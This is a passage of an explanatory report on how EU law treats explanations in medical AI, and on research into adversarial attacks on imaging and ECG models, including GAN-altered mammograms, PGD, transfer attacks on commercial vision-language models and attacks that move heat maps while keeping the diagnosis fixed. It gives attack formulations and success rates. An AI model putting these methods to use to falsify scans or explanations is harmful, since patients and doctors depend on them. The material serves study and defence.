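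Article 13 mentions explanation only in its list of what the instructions must contain, and only "where applicable". The natural reading is that if a system can produce a heat map, the instructions must describe this ability. A manufacturer whose system has no such feature would have nothing to describe. On a broader reading, the item applies whenever a deployer needs an explanation, but it would be odd for lawmakers to put a major design requirement in a list of what a manual must contain.

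MDCG has some support elsewhere in the Act. Recital 72, part of the Act's introduction, states that providers should design high-risk systems so that deployers can understand how they work. But recitals help courts interpret a law and do not create duties by themselves. Article 14 mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what overseers should take into account when they are available. The MDR requires manufacturers to document how their software processes inputs and generates outputs, but this information belongs mainly in the technical file, which is read by the notified body rather than the doctor.

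The law therefore requires interpretability, but it requires an explanation of each diagnosis only when a doctor could not use the output properly without one. That may often be the case. For example, a doctor told only to stop a patient's blood thinner will find it hard to use that instruction appropriately without knowing whether it was prompted by a bleeding risk, a drug interaction or an error in the record. The argument for requiring an explanation is much weaker for a fracture detector, because a radiologist can compare its output with the film in seconds.

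The guidance may matter more than its legal status suggests, because a manufacturer that follows it can cite it when a notified body asks about transparency. But neither the guidance nor the Act includes a test of whether explanations are faithful or stable. The instructions for use must be correct, which would rule out describing a heat map as proof of how the model decided when it is only an estimate. MDCG also wants interfaces that make outputs "meaningful and trustworthy", but a plausible explanation can make an output look trustworthy even if it misrepresents how the model decided.

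### Whether the explanation needs protection

In Question 22 of the guidance, on cybersecurity, MDCG tells manufacturers to guard against unauthorised access, manipulation and the poisoning of data and models, to secure data in storage and in transit, and to detect and respond to incidents. It wants them to consider security from early in the design, and makes it part of risk management, quality management and the notified body's assessment. The assets to protect include the training data, the trained model and the underlying computer systems.

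No answer in the guidance treats the explanation as something to secure. The answers on transparency present it as a way to make the system safer, and the answer on cybersecurity omits it. The list of assets gives only examples, so manufacturers may add the heat map, but nothing prompts them to.

Article 15 handles attacks on the explanation unevenly:

| Attack | Position under Article 15 |
|---|---|
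| Someone plants false labels in the training data | Named, as data poisoning |
| Someone alters an X-ray to change the diagnosis, whether or not the heat map changes | Named, as an adversarial example |
| Someone alters an X-ray to change only the heat map | Not named, but covered if the heat map is an output |
| The vendor shows explanations produced by a different model | Outside the article, because the vendor is not a third party |

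The third case depends on what counts as an output. The Act defines an AI system as one that generates outputs "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". A rationale written by a language model is clearly content. A post-hoc heat map is less clearly an output, although it appears on the same screen as part of the same product. Article 15 also protects the system's use, which an explanation-only attack alters when it leads a doctor to dismiss a correct finding. But the specific duty concerns inputs that cause the model to make a mistake, and here the model's diagnosis is right.

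The rules on oversight provide a stronger argument for protecting explanations. MDCG treats human oversight as a way to reduce risk. If a manufacturer relies on doctors to catch wrong diagnoses by checking the heat map, anyone who can forge the heat map can disable that safeguard. The Act requires manufacturers to manage known and reasonably foreseeable risks, and researchers have published attacks on explanations for years. A notified body could reasonably ask for evidence that the heat map resists tampering before accepting it as a safeguard, although the guidance does not call for such evidence.

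Two other duties could help a hospital discover an attack after it happens. High-risk systems must automatically record events while they operate, and deployers must monitor the systems and inform the manufacturer where relevant. A log that kept each heat map with its diagnosis would let an investigator check for sudden changes in what the system highlights. The guidance describes logs of the system's performance and behaviour but does not specify that they should include explanations.

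Device manufacturers also cannot rely on the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general security law for digital products, to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. The 2026 amendment treats a high-risk system as meeting those requirements if it satisfies certain conditions under the Act, but medical devices are outside the Act's scope, as MDCG points out.

### The patient's right to an explanation

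Articles 13 and 14 serve hospitals and doctors. Article 86 gives patients a separate right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of decisions that a deployer bases on a high-risk system's output. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way, and the person considers that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

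Article 86 covers only systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which contains sensitive uses of AI such as assessing creditworthiness. Medical devices are high-risk by another route, because Annex I lists the MDR and the IVDR among the EU's product safety laws. A patient whose cancer the chest X-ray system missed therefore has no right to an explanation under Article 86, even though a wrong diagnosis seems to fit the article's description.

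Some health-related systems do fall under Annex III. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* lists those that decide eligibility for public healthcare, set prices for life and health insurance, or prioritise emergency calls and emergency patients. In examples from the European Commission, a system that evaluates who is eligible for preventive screening is high-risk, but one that only identifies people in need of preventive care is not, provided nobody uses its output to influence who gets access.

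An emergency triage system may be both a medical device and an Annex III system. MDCG says Annex I alone should then prevail, but it is addressing only which certification procedure to follow. The amended Act also settles only the procedure. Since Annex III still lists the system, the patient arguably keeps the right to an explanation.

It is also unclear whether anyone can use the right yet. Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027. When the MDCG considered a similar gap for medical devices, it concluded that no device was high-risk before the classification rule applied. By that reasoning, Article 86 would cover no systems until December 2027.

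Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), patients, like anyone else subject to an automated decision, can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. The EU's highest court interpreted this right on 27 February 2025, in a case about a phone contract. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found the customer's credit standing insufficient. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the customer was entitled to an explanation that made it possible to understand and challenge the decision.

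According to the Data Protection Hub's summary of the ruling, *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the company must explain the procedure and principles behind the decision. It does not have to hand over its algorithm. For most people, an explanation is also more useful, since a page of formulas would tell them little about why they were refused.

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its calculation logic and exact data sources were trade secrets. Austrian law generally denied access to information when disclosure would endanger such secrets, but the German-language site datenschutz notizen describes that rule as contrary to EU law after the ruling. A company that objects must instead let a court or data-protection authority examine the information in private and weigh secrecy against access. The case concerned trade secrets, not security, but a similar procedure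 could let an authority check an explanation without publishing details that would help an attacker. *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025) also dealt with verifying the accuracy of the information provided, which is closer to faithfulness than anything in Article 13.

How far this helps patients depends on whether a diagnosis counts as an automated decision. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that calculating a score can itself be such a decision if, as the legal site Mondaq reports, a third party "draws strongly" on the score when entering into or ending a contract. A similar test in medicine would favour a patient whom a clinic sends home on the software's "normal" result alone, but not one whose doctor examined the film and reached an independent conclusion. A doctor affected by automation bias falls in between,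 and the patient would struggle to prove how much the doctor relied on the software.

### The timetable and the attempt to move devices out

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify the Act through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Device manufacturers' trade associations went further and asked for a single procedure under device law. The European Parliament proposed moving the MDR and the IVDR from Section A of Annex I to Section B. The Act's high-risk requirements do not apply directly to products in Section B. Lawmakers instead write equivalent requirements into the law for each type of product.

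The attempt failed. According to the trade association MedTech Europe, negotiations between the EU institutions broke down on 28 April 2026, and the compromise they reached in early May contained no separate approach for medical technology. The final amendment, in force since 27 July, moved only machinery to Section B. Devices stayed in Section A but gained another year, and several other deadlines fall before their new start date:

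| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidelines on avoiding duplicate work under the AI Act and product laws |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify which overlapping duties it will limit |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules start for Annex III systems |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for device notified bodies to apply for designation under the AI Act |
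| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules start for medical devices |

The Commission's power to limit overlapping duties extends to Articles 13, 14 and 15. The Commission may limit a duty only where device law gives equal or better protection and the overall level of protection does not fall. It could plausibly limit parts of Article 13, because device law already has detailed rules on instructions for use. The duties in Article 15 to protect against attacks should be harder to limit, given MDCG's view that device law does not explicitly address the risks specific to AI.

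Many devices will stay exempt for longer. If a manufacturer lawfully sells one unit of a system before 2 August 2028, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, unless the design changes significantly. With this rule, the European Parliament and Council departed from the joint guidance, which counted each unit separately and still gives the old 2027 date. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030.

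This grace period could discourage improvements. A manufacturer that retrains its chest X-ray model to resist altered images, or replaces an unreliable heat map with a better one, may change the design enough to bring the whole system under the Act. It could avoid the extra work by leaving the model as it is. Small security fixes probably would not count as significant changes, but retraining changes a model's behaviour, so it is unclear when a fix becomes a redesign.

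The dispute over Section B continues in a separate Commission proposal of 16 December 2025, which would revise the MDR and the IVDR and move both to Section B. *Simplification for AI Medical Devices?* (Kaufmann, Eisenmenger and Fröhlich, 2026) explains that the Commission would then have to set AI requirements within device law, taking the Act's high-risk chapter into account. The proposal was still pending in May 2026, when Taylor Wessing expected it to become the main forum for settling how the two laws fit together. If it passes in that form, the transparency and cybersecurity duties could survive, but their wording would depend on rules the Commission has yet to write.

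The technical standards are late as well. A manufacturer that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement, so the standards would clarify what words such as "appropriate" mean in practice. A joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC is working on them. The July amendment cites the late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities as reasons for postponing the high-risk rules. It also requires the Commission to request standards that would cover the AI Act and product laws together.

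Until August 2028, manufacturers must still meet the MDR's own requirements on software security, risk management and information for users. Under these requirements, the maker of a chest X-ray system must already protect it against unauthorised access and describe its limitations. The requirements do not mention adversarial examples or data poisoning, and no harmonised AI standard specifies how large an alteration to an X-ray a model should withstand.

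## Altered scans that change the diagnosis: the mammography reader study

An attacker can reverse an AI's diagnosis by changing each pixel of a scan too slightly for a radiologist to see, or by redrawing part of the scan to add or remove a tumour. In 2021, researchers in Pittsburgh used the second method on mammograms and measured how often the altered images fooled a diagnostic model and how often breast radiologists noticed the changes.

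### How an invisible change can flip a diagnosis

Developers train a model by adjusting its parameters to reduce its errors on known cases. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the image to increase the error. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, give the standard form of the problem. With a perturbation budget for each pixel, it is:

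maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i.

Here x is the original image, y is the correct diagnosis and δ is the list of changes to the pixels. The loss L measures how wrong the model's output is.

The simplest case is a linear model, which multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results to get a score. A score above zero means "disease". To raise the score as far as the budget allows, the attacker brightens every pixel with a positive weight by ε and darkens every pixel with a negative weight by ε. Each change raises the score, and the total increase is ε × Σ|wᵢ|.

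Suppose a healthy patient's film has 10,000 pixels with brightness values from 0 to 1, the average absolute weight is 0.01, and ε is also 0.01. Each pixel moves the score by 0.0001 on average, but together they move it by 0.01 × 10,000 × 0.01 = 1.0, enough to raise it from -0.5 to +0.5. The usual formula for turning a score into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), gives 38% before the attack and 62% after it. The diagnosis flips, although no pixel has changed by more than 1% of the brightness range.

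Random noise is far weaker than an attack because most of its changes cancel out. If every weight has a size of 0.01 and each pixel randomly moves up or down, the typical shift is about 0.01, compared with 1.0 for an attack. A model that is accurate on grainy films may therefore still fail under attack.

A neural network behaves roughly like a linear model over very small changes to its input, with the derivative of the loss for each pixel in place of the weight. The most common attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), changes the image in many small steps, recalculating the derivatives after each step and trimming any change that exceeds the budget. This requires white-box access. An attacker without it can calculate the changes on a substitute model and try them on the real one. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to learn the same unreliable patterns, as Wiedeman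 and Wang (2024) explain in *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*.

Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, tried both approaches on three medical classifiers with an ε of 0.02:

| Task | Accuracy on original images | Under white-box attack | Under black-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs | 91.0% | 0% | 0.01% |
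| Collapsed lung in chest X-rays | 94.9% | 0% | 15.1% |
| Melanoma in skin photographs | 87.6% | 0% | 37.9% |

The black-box figures somewhat overstate the attacker's success, because the substitute model had the same architecture as the target. Under white-box attack, the models' average confidence in their wrong answers was 100%, so a doctor could not have used low confidence as a warning.

Medical images may be easier to attack than everyday photographs. *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence* (Zbrzezny and Grzybowski, 2023) describes work by Ma and colleagues, who found that smaller perturbations were enough for a successful attack. Ma's team attributed this partly to the complex textures of biological tissue, which create areas where a model's output is very sensitive to small changes. They also blamed the use of large networks that were designed for everyday photographs and then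 adapted to medical tasks.

### Redrawing mammograms

Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, collected 4,346 mammograms from 1,284 women, 366 of whom had cancer confirmed by biopsy. They trained a model on 80% of the data to distinguish mammograms with cancer from those without, and kept 10% for the final test.

The researchers altered the mammograms using generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN consists of a generator that produces images and a discriminator that tries to tell them from real ones. Training continues until the discriminator can barely separate the two. The researchers trained one generator to make cancerous mammograms look healthy and another to make healthy ones look cancerous. They penalized departures from the original image, which kept most of each breast unchanged.

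The diagnostic model got 363 of the 438 test images right. When the team replaced those 363 with their altered versions, the model changed its answer on 251 of them, or 69.1%. Removing cancer worked far more often than adding it:

| Change | Images the model first got right | Altered versions that fooled it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer removed | 44 of 74 | 42 of 44 (95.5%) |
| Cancer added | 319 of 364 | 209 of 319 (65.5%) |

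The first row is more worrying because a false "healthy" is usually the more dangerous error in screening. However, this model had already missed 30 of the 74 cancerous images before anyone altered them, and a model biased towards "healthy" is easy to push further in that direction. The attack also had an advantage because the discriminator began as a copy of the diagnostic model. The researchers suggest that an attacker could train a GAN on mammograms from elsewhere, but they did not test this.

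The researchers worked with images of 1,728 by 1,408 pixels, well below the originals' resolution, because GANs become unstable on larger images. They also tried a lower resolution and concluded that the sharper fakes were more likely to fool the model. However, the overall success rates were nearly the same, at 69.1% for the higher resolution and 69.4% for the lower.

### Whether radiologists could tell

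Five breast-imaging specialists then looked for the fakes. Four were experienced radiologists and one was a trainee with less than a year in the field. For each image, they answered whether it was real, not real or impossible to tell, without making a diagnosis.

After some practice on real films, the readers judged 436 images, half of them altered. They then trained on 100 examples, each showing an original, its altered version and a picture of the difference between them, with no further guidance. Finally, they judged 440 new images, again half altered.

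| Reader (years in breast imaging) | Altered images caught, before → after training | Real images recognised, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (14) | 29% → 30% | 94% → 85% |
| 2 (13) | 51% → 65% | 65% → 49% |
| 3 (12) | 35% → 51% | 100% → 97% |
| 4 (7) | 71% → 70% | 94% → 95% |
| 5 (under 1) | 44% → 27% | 61% → 65% |

On average, training raised the share of fakes caught from 46% to 49% and lowered the share of real images recognised as real from 83% to 78%. Only Reader 3 clearly got better at telling real images from fakes. Reader 2 caught more fakes but also called more than half of the real images fake, which suggests that this reader became more suspicious rather than more skilled. The trainee got worse at spotting fakes.

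Neither experience nor time spent explains the differences between readers. The reader who did best before training had seven years' experience, and three of the others had more. The best reader spent 51 minutes on the first set, while the trainee spent 136 minutes and did little better than chance.

Zhou and colleagues consider some extra false alarms acceptable if radiologists catch more fakes, but whether the trade-off is acceptable depends on how common fakes are. Half of the test images were altered. If an attacker instead altered one film in 10,000, a reader as good as Reader 4 would wrongly reject about 600 real films for every altered one, and would still miss about three in ten altered films. Visual inspection might help once a hospital suspects an attack, but it would be a poor routine check.

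The readers had no patient histories or earlier scans to compare, which made the test harder than clinical work. But it was also easier because they knew they were looking for fakes, while a radiologist with a full worklist is looking for cancer. The study did not measure how often the altered films would have led radiologists to a wrong diagnosis, which matters more to the patient than whether they could recognise a fake.

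### Redrawn tissue and pixel-level noise

Pixel-level noise doesn't change the visible anatomy, so an expert who reads the scan independently can still catch the AI's error. Zhou and colleagues therefore argue that noise is easier for an expert to catch than redrawn tissue. But this safeguard works only if an expert reads the scan. In 2018 the FDA authorised the first AI system that could diagnose from images without a clinician's input, and no radiologist would check the images in that case.

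Redrawing the tissue in a scan falsifies the evidence that both the model and the doctor rely on. If a tumour has been added to a mammogram, a model that detects cancer has classified the image correctly and is wrong only about the patient. Its heat map may accurately highlight the tumour, and a doctor who checks that area will see it too. Better explanations therefore offer little protection against this attack. The doctor would need other evidence, such as last year's mammogram, or proof that someone had changed the file.

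*Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020) nevertheless treats noise as a more likely threat than generated changes, because a scan is certain to look realistic if the noise is kept small. Generated changes are hard to control and may require a large training set.

Image generators have improved since then. In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) redrew whole X-rays with a diffusion model, which learns to produce images by removing noise. They aimed to change the AI's output while keeping the clinical findings the same. They measured the effect by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random diseased film above a random healthy one. For one network looking for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, AUC fell from 0.79 to 0.39, which means the network scored the healthy film higher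 more often than not.

A clinician gave the same reading before and after the attack for 95.9% of the atelectasis images, but for only 73.8% when the task covered many diseases. In about a quarter of the multi-disease cases, the redrawing changed the clinician's reading, so the AI may have been right to change its answer. Pal and colleagues also report that their attack did more damage than PGD. However, their PGD attack lowered one network's AUC on the atelectasis task only from 0.76 to 0.75, whereas PGD has reduced accuracy to zero in other studies, so the comparison may exaggerate the newer method's advantage.

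### Recent imaging and heart-monitoring models

Newer models are still vulnerable unless their developers have trained them to resist attack. In the fracture experiment by Najafi and colleagues, a standard network's accuracy fell from 93.5% to zero at an ε of 4/255, slightly smaller than the ε used in the 2018 tests. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging* (Neethunath, Gladston Raj and Pradeepan, 2025) reports that all five network designs tested on skin cancer images were highly vulnerable after ordinary training.

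Vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, have the same problem. *SafeMed-R1* (Pramana, Ray and colleagues, 2025) tested them on eight kinds of medical image. Models adapted to medicine in the usual way answered 95% of questions correctly on the original images but only about 25% under a PGD attack.

Attacks can also work on commercial models whose parameters are secret. In *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.1 correctly reported a lung opacity on a chest X-ray with high confidence, but gave a different diagnosis after the image was altered. *When Background Matters* (2026) includes examples of attacks that misdirected the diagnoses of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and other models on images ranging from mammograms to ultrasound. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, and these results do not show how well those would resist such attacks.

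Ordinary PGD attacks on electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, leave square steps in the trace that no heart would produce. Wiedeman and Wang describe how Han and colleagues smoothed the changes so that the altered traces looked natural, and the models still misclassified them.

Jia and Liao (2025), in *SCAR*, looked for a single pattern that would work on any patient's ECG, which would save an attacker from calculating a new change for each patient. Changes too small to notice (around 10 microvolts) failed because heartbeats vary so much from person to person, so Jia and Liao designed a pattern to resemble a plausible heart signal. It succeeded 82% of the time on the model they built it for and 58% of the time on a different one.

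### Why medicine might attract such attacks

Finlayson and Kohane's team argued in 2018 that medicine is especially exposed to manipulation, and Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues developed the argument in *Science* in March 2019. Their main concern was financial incentives. US doctors often earn more by doing more procedures, while insurers try to pay for fewer. Some doctors already exaggerate the work they bill for, and the *Science* article puts medical fraud at $250 billion.

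If insurers required an AI's confirmation before paying, dishonest doctors would have a reason to fool the AI. The 2018 preprint cites a Florida dermatologist who received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary operations. An insurer could try to prevent such fraud by having a melanoma classifier check every photograph, but a dermatologist could alter the photographs before submitting them. Insurers might cheat too, by altering mildly abnormal retinal images to avoid paying for eye surgery. A drug company could alter the scans taken after treatment to make its drug look effective.

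The attacker would be harder to catch in borderline cases. Specialists often disagree about these, so an auditor who reviewed an altered photograph might have no clear answer to compare with the AI's.

The preprint's third argument is that medical images are highly standardised. An altered road sign has to fool a car at different distances, angles and times of day, but hospitals take X-rays in set positions with set exposures. This matters more for physical attacks than for edits to the digital file, because lighting and angle no longer vary once the image exists. Finlayson and colleagues also tested a visible patch that works on any image and suggested that an eye doctor could fix one to a camera lens.

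### Simpler ways to do the same harm

Gilmer and colleagues object that real attackers rarely need invisible perturbations. A vandal could make a self-driving car miss a stop sign by calculating a subtle pattern of stickers, but knocking the sign over would be easier. They looked for a realistic attack in which the altered input had to be indistinguishable from the original and found no compelling example.

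The objection also applies to hospitals. A person who can rewrite scans in the image archive could also delete them, swap two patients' names or encrypt the archive and demand a ransom. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) make a similar point about a published attack on software that detects improper access to patient records. The attack assumed that a nurse or doctor knew the detection model's internals and much of the hospital's access log, which had about 82,000 entries a week. They estimate that a doctor would see about 140 of those. An IT employee might have the necessary access, but could then bypass the detector.

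The best answer to this objection is the case of fraud, because the dermatologist who takes the photograph does not have to break into anything. The dermatologist could instead submit a picture of another patient's melanoma, but Finlayson and Kohane's team points out that skin photographs, X-rays and retinal images can be almost as distinctive as fingerprints, so an insurer could check whether an image matches the patient's earlier ones. A perturbation leaves those distinctive features intact. In its *Science* article, the team therefore expects fraudsters to start with swapped images and turn to perturbations once insurers begin checking identities.

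Even then, changing the camera angle may be easier than adding invisible perturbations. The same article notes that rotating an image to a particular angle can fool some models, and a dermatologist can hold a camera at any angle. Invisible perturbations are worth the trouble only if the insurer relies on an AI, checks the patient's identity and can't be fooled by a well-chosen photograph.

An attacker might also choose a perturbation for secrecy. Staff would soon notice a missing scan or a ransom demand, but they might mistake a wrong diagnosis for one of the AI's ordinary errors. Secrecy would matter to someone who wanted to harm a particular patient, or to a company that needed its trial results to survive an audit.

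People who consider the threat serious also point to weak hospital security. According to *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, imaging systems have more security problems than any other kind of connected medical device, partly because the standard format for medical images dates from before cybersecurity was a concern. AuntMinnie's *AI-cyberterrorism in radiology* describes how an intruder might enter a scanner room at night, when security is short-staffed, and reach an internal network that treats every connected device as trusted. Weak security shows that someone could alter scans, but it also makes simpler attacks easier, so it doesn't show that an attacker would choose to alter scans.

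None of these studies documents such an attack on a real patient's scan. In 2019, Finlayson and Bowers's team wrote that nobody had yet found one in health care. The same year, Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, where two of the team worked, said adversarial examples had "yet to make a significant impact in the wild". Seven years later, Pal and colleagues still described malicious use as a theoretical possibility.

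The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that attackers prefer simpler methods, because a doctor would not be able to see a successful perturbation. The *Science* article proposes that hospitals store a digital fingerprint of each image when they take it, so investigators could later tell whether anyone had changed the file.

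## Attacks on the explanation: the 2026 stability tests in medical imaging

An attacker can harm a patient without changing the diagnosis. Suppose a doctor uses a heat map to decide where to take a biopsy. If someone has moved the highlight to healthy skin, the biopsy may come back clear even though the model correctly labelled the lesion as malignant. *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition* (Repetto, Maljkovic et al., 2026) measured how much small changes to medical images can alter these maps. Most of the methods it tested were unstable, and some heat maps changed as much after ordinary image compression as they did under attack.

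### Why a heat map can change when the diagnosis does not

Repetto and colleagues credit Ghorbani, Abid and Zou with first showing, in 2019, that a slight change to an image can transform its heat map. The same year, Dombrowski and colleagues showed that an attacker can make the map match any picture they choose without changing the prediction. They traced the problem to the geometry of the model's output.

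Many heat maps depend on the derivatives of the score, which measure how much the score changes when each pixel changes slightly. Two nearly identical images can have almost the same score but different derivatives, just as two neighbouring points on rippled sand can have almost the same height but slope in different directions. If the score varies more smoothly, like the height of a gentle hillside, the derivatives change slowly from one image to the next.

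For example, suppose a pixel's brightness runs from 0 to 1, and the score ripples as the pixel gets brighter. Each ripple is 0.01 long and rises 0.001 above its middle level. Halfway up a ripple, the slope is about 0.63. If the attacker brightens the pixel by 0.0025 from there, which is less than one of the 255 steps in a normal image, the score rises by only 0.001 but reaches the top of the ripple, where the slope is zero. A map of the slopes would colour this pixel before the change and leave it blank afterwards.

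The same reasoning applies to a whole image. If s is the list of slopes, δ the list of changes to the pixels, and H the table of curvatures (how quickly each slope changes as each pixel changes), then for small changes:

change in score ≈ s·δ + ½ δ·Hδ

change in slopes ≈ Hδ

The attacker wants Hδ to be large and s·δ to be close to zero. In an image with 50,000 pixels, many combinations of changes keep s·δ close to zero, and if the surface is strongly curved, some of them will also make Hδ large. The remaining term, ½ δ·Hδ, stays small because it contains the tiny change δ twice.

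The output surface of many networks consists of flat facets, so it has no curvature in the strict sense. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that the slope is constant on each facet and jumps at the edges, while the score stays continuous. A small step across an edge can therefore change the map substantially while barely changing the score. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) derives the link between curvature and unstable maps for a simplified single-layer model.

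Vadillo and colleagues describe a competing account, in which the cause is the gap between the model that makes the prediction and the separate method that explains it. This gap can't be the only cause, because attackers have also changed the explanations of prototype-based classifiers. These classifiers diagnose by comparing the image with typical examples, so the explanation is part of the prediction.

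If the curvature account is right, a method called SmoothGrad should resist attack better than a map of the plain slopes. SmoothGrad makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, and averages their slopes. If the noise is wider than the ripples, the ripples' slopes mostly cancel out and the general trend remains.

### Setting up the attack

Repetto's team, from universities in Genoa and Venice, treated the attack as a problem with constraints. In slightly adapted symbols, the attacker looks for an altered image x′ that will:

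minimise the average of g(f, x′)ᵢ over the k most important pixels in the original map,

subject to F(x′) = F(x), and |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i.

The attack reduces the importance assigned to the brightest part of the heat map, so the remaining importance lies elsewhere. The first constraint keeps the diagnosis the same, and the second keeps the change to the image small. In the main tests, the limit on that change, ε, was 2/255, half the limit used to reduce a fracture model's accuracy to zero in the study by Najafi and colleagues. The attack is white-box because it needs the model's derivatives. It only moves the highlight away from its original location, whereas Dombrowski's team could choose where it went.

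The researchers used three public image collections: 10,015 close-up photographs of skin lesions with seven possible diagnoses, 109,309 retinal scans with four, and 5,856 chest X-rays of children, either normal or with pneumonia. They trained eight networks on each collection. Four were convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, and four were vision transformers, which divide it into patches and learn how the patches relate. All were 91% to 95% accurate.

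The researchers tested eight explanation methods on the convolutional networks and two on the transformers, attacking 100 random images for each method. They also tested the methods without an attacker by lowering the contrast of every test image, compressing it as a JPEG or adding speckle noise, a grainy pattern that sensors can produce.

No standard measure exists for the similarity of two heat maps, so they used three:

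- **Distance** adds up the differences between the maps pixel by pixel. Zero means the maps are identical, and there is no fixed maximum.
- **Structural similarity** compares the maps' brightness, contrast and pattern, roughly as a human eye would. It runs from 0 (very different) to 1 (identical).
- **Agreement**, which the team devised, blurs each map slightly and then compares how the two maps spread importance over the image. It also runs from 0 to 1.

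After blurring, a highlight that shifts by one pixel counts as almost unchanged, which makes sense if both pixels belong to the same lesion. Distance is less useful for comparing methods, because a method that colours large areas can produce large distances even when its maps look alike.

### Which heat maps held

The results for one convolutional network, ResNet-50, on the chest X-rays show the main patterns. Each cell gives structural similarity, then agreement:

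| Method | Attack | Lower contrast | JPEG compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.64, 0.75 | 0.61, 0.74 | 0.63, 0.76 |
| FinerCAM | 0.43, 0.55 | 0.88, 0.88 | 0.59, 0.71 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.41, 0.58 | 0.90, 0.91 | 0.73, 0.82 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.41, 0.53 | 0.87, 0.88 | 0.59, 0.71 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.39, 0.65 | 0.63, 0.78 | 0.30, 0.63 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.32, 0.67 | 0.49, 0.74 | 0.27, 0.64 |
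| Plain slopes | 0.31, 0.76 | 0.42, 0.80 | 0.33, 0.76 |
| Slope × brightness | 0.31, 0.67 | 0.34, 0.70 | 0.29, 0.65 |

SmoothGrad resisted the attack best, as the curvature account predicts. It had the highest or joint highest structural similarity in 11 of the 12 combinations of the four convolutional networks and three collections, with scores from 0.62 to 0.93.

SmoothGrad's scores in the table are almost the same whatever happened to the X-ray. A likely reason is that the method adds fresh random noise each time it runs, so two maps of the same unaltered X-ray might differ about as much. If so, the 0.64 score reflects SmoothGrad's randomness more than the attack's effect.

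The Grad-CAM methods did very well when contrast fell but badly under attack. Grad-CAM++ averaged 0.90 with reduced contrast and 0.41 under attack. A hospital that tested heat maps only on films of varying quality would probably choose Grad-CAM++ and conclude that its maps were stable. The effect of the attack also varied widely between patients, with a standard deviation of 0.21 for Grad-CAM++.

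For the map of plain slopes, compression did about as much damage as the attack (0.33 against 0.31). The comparison isn't quite fair, because compression can change a pixel by more than two brightness levels. Compression also lowered the network's accuracy from 94% to 87%, so some maps must have changed because the diagnosis did, as they should in a good map. Lower contrast left accuracy at 94%, but structural similarity still fell to 0.42. A doctor could see quite different maps for the same patient depending on the scanner's settings.

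The measures differ most for the plain slopes, which have the joint lowest structural similarity under attack but the highest agreement. Repetto and colleagues take this to mean that individual pixels changed while the overall layout remained. But the original map could also have been too scattered to have much of a layout, since two unrelated maps that each spread importance over the whole chest will overlap a good deal. Comparing the maps of two unrelated patients would help to separate these possibilities.

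None of the three measures shows whether the highlight still covers the diseased area. A map could change a lot within a lesion and still guide a biopsy needle to the right place, while a small shift across the lesion's edge might guide it to the wrong one.

The transformers varied more. AttnLRP, which passes importance backwards through the network layer by layer, kept a structural similarity of 0.92 on the chest X-rays with a standard vision transformer. The other method, LibraGrad, scored 0.27 on the same network. But AttnLRP scored 0.53 with MedViT, a transformer designed for medical images, and its maps were least stable with MedViT on all three collections. A vendor's choice of network can therefore matter as much as its choice of explanation method.

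AttnLRP's high scores may also overstate its stability. On skin images with the standard transformer, its maps' structural similarity to the originals was 0.95 under attack but 0.76 after JPEG compression. An attack should find the most damaging change it can, so either its budget was too small to allow much damage or the search missed worse changes. When the team raised the budget, up to 16/255, the maps moved further from the originals.

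### Changing the diagnosis and keeping the explanation

An attacker who wants to change the diagnosis has reason to keep the heat map looking normal, because a strange one might reveal the attack. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2020 that an attacker can change an image's classification while keeping its heat map much the same. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with signals recorded over time, including ECGs, in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks*.

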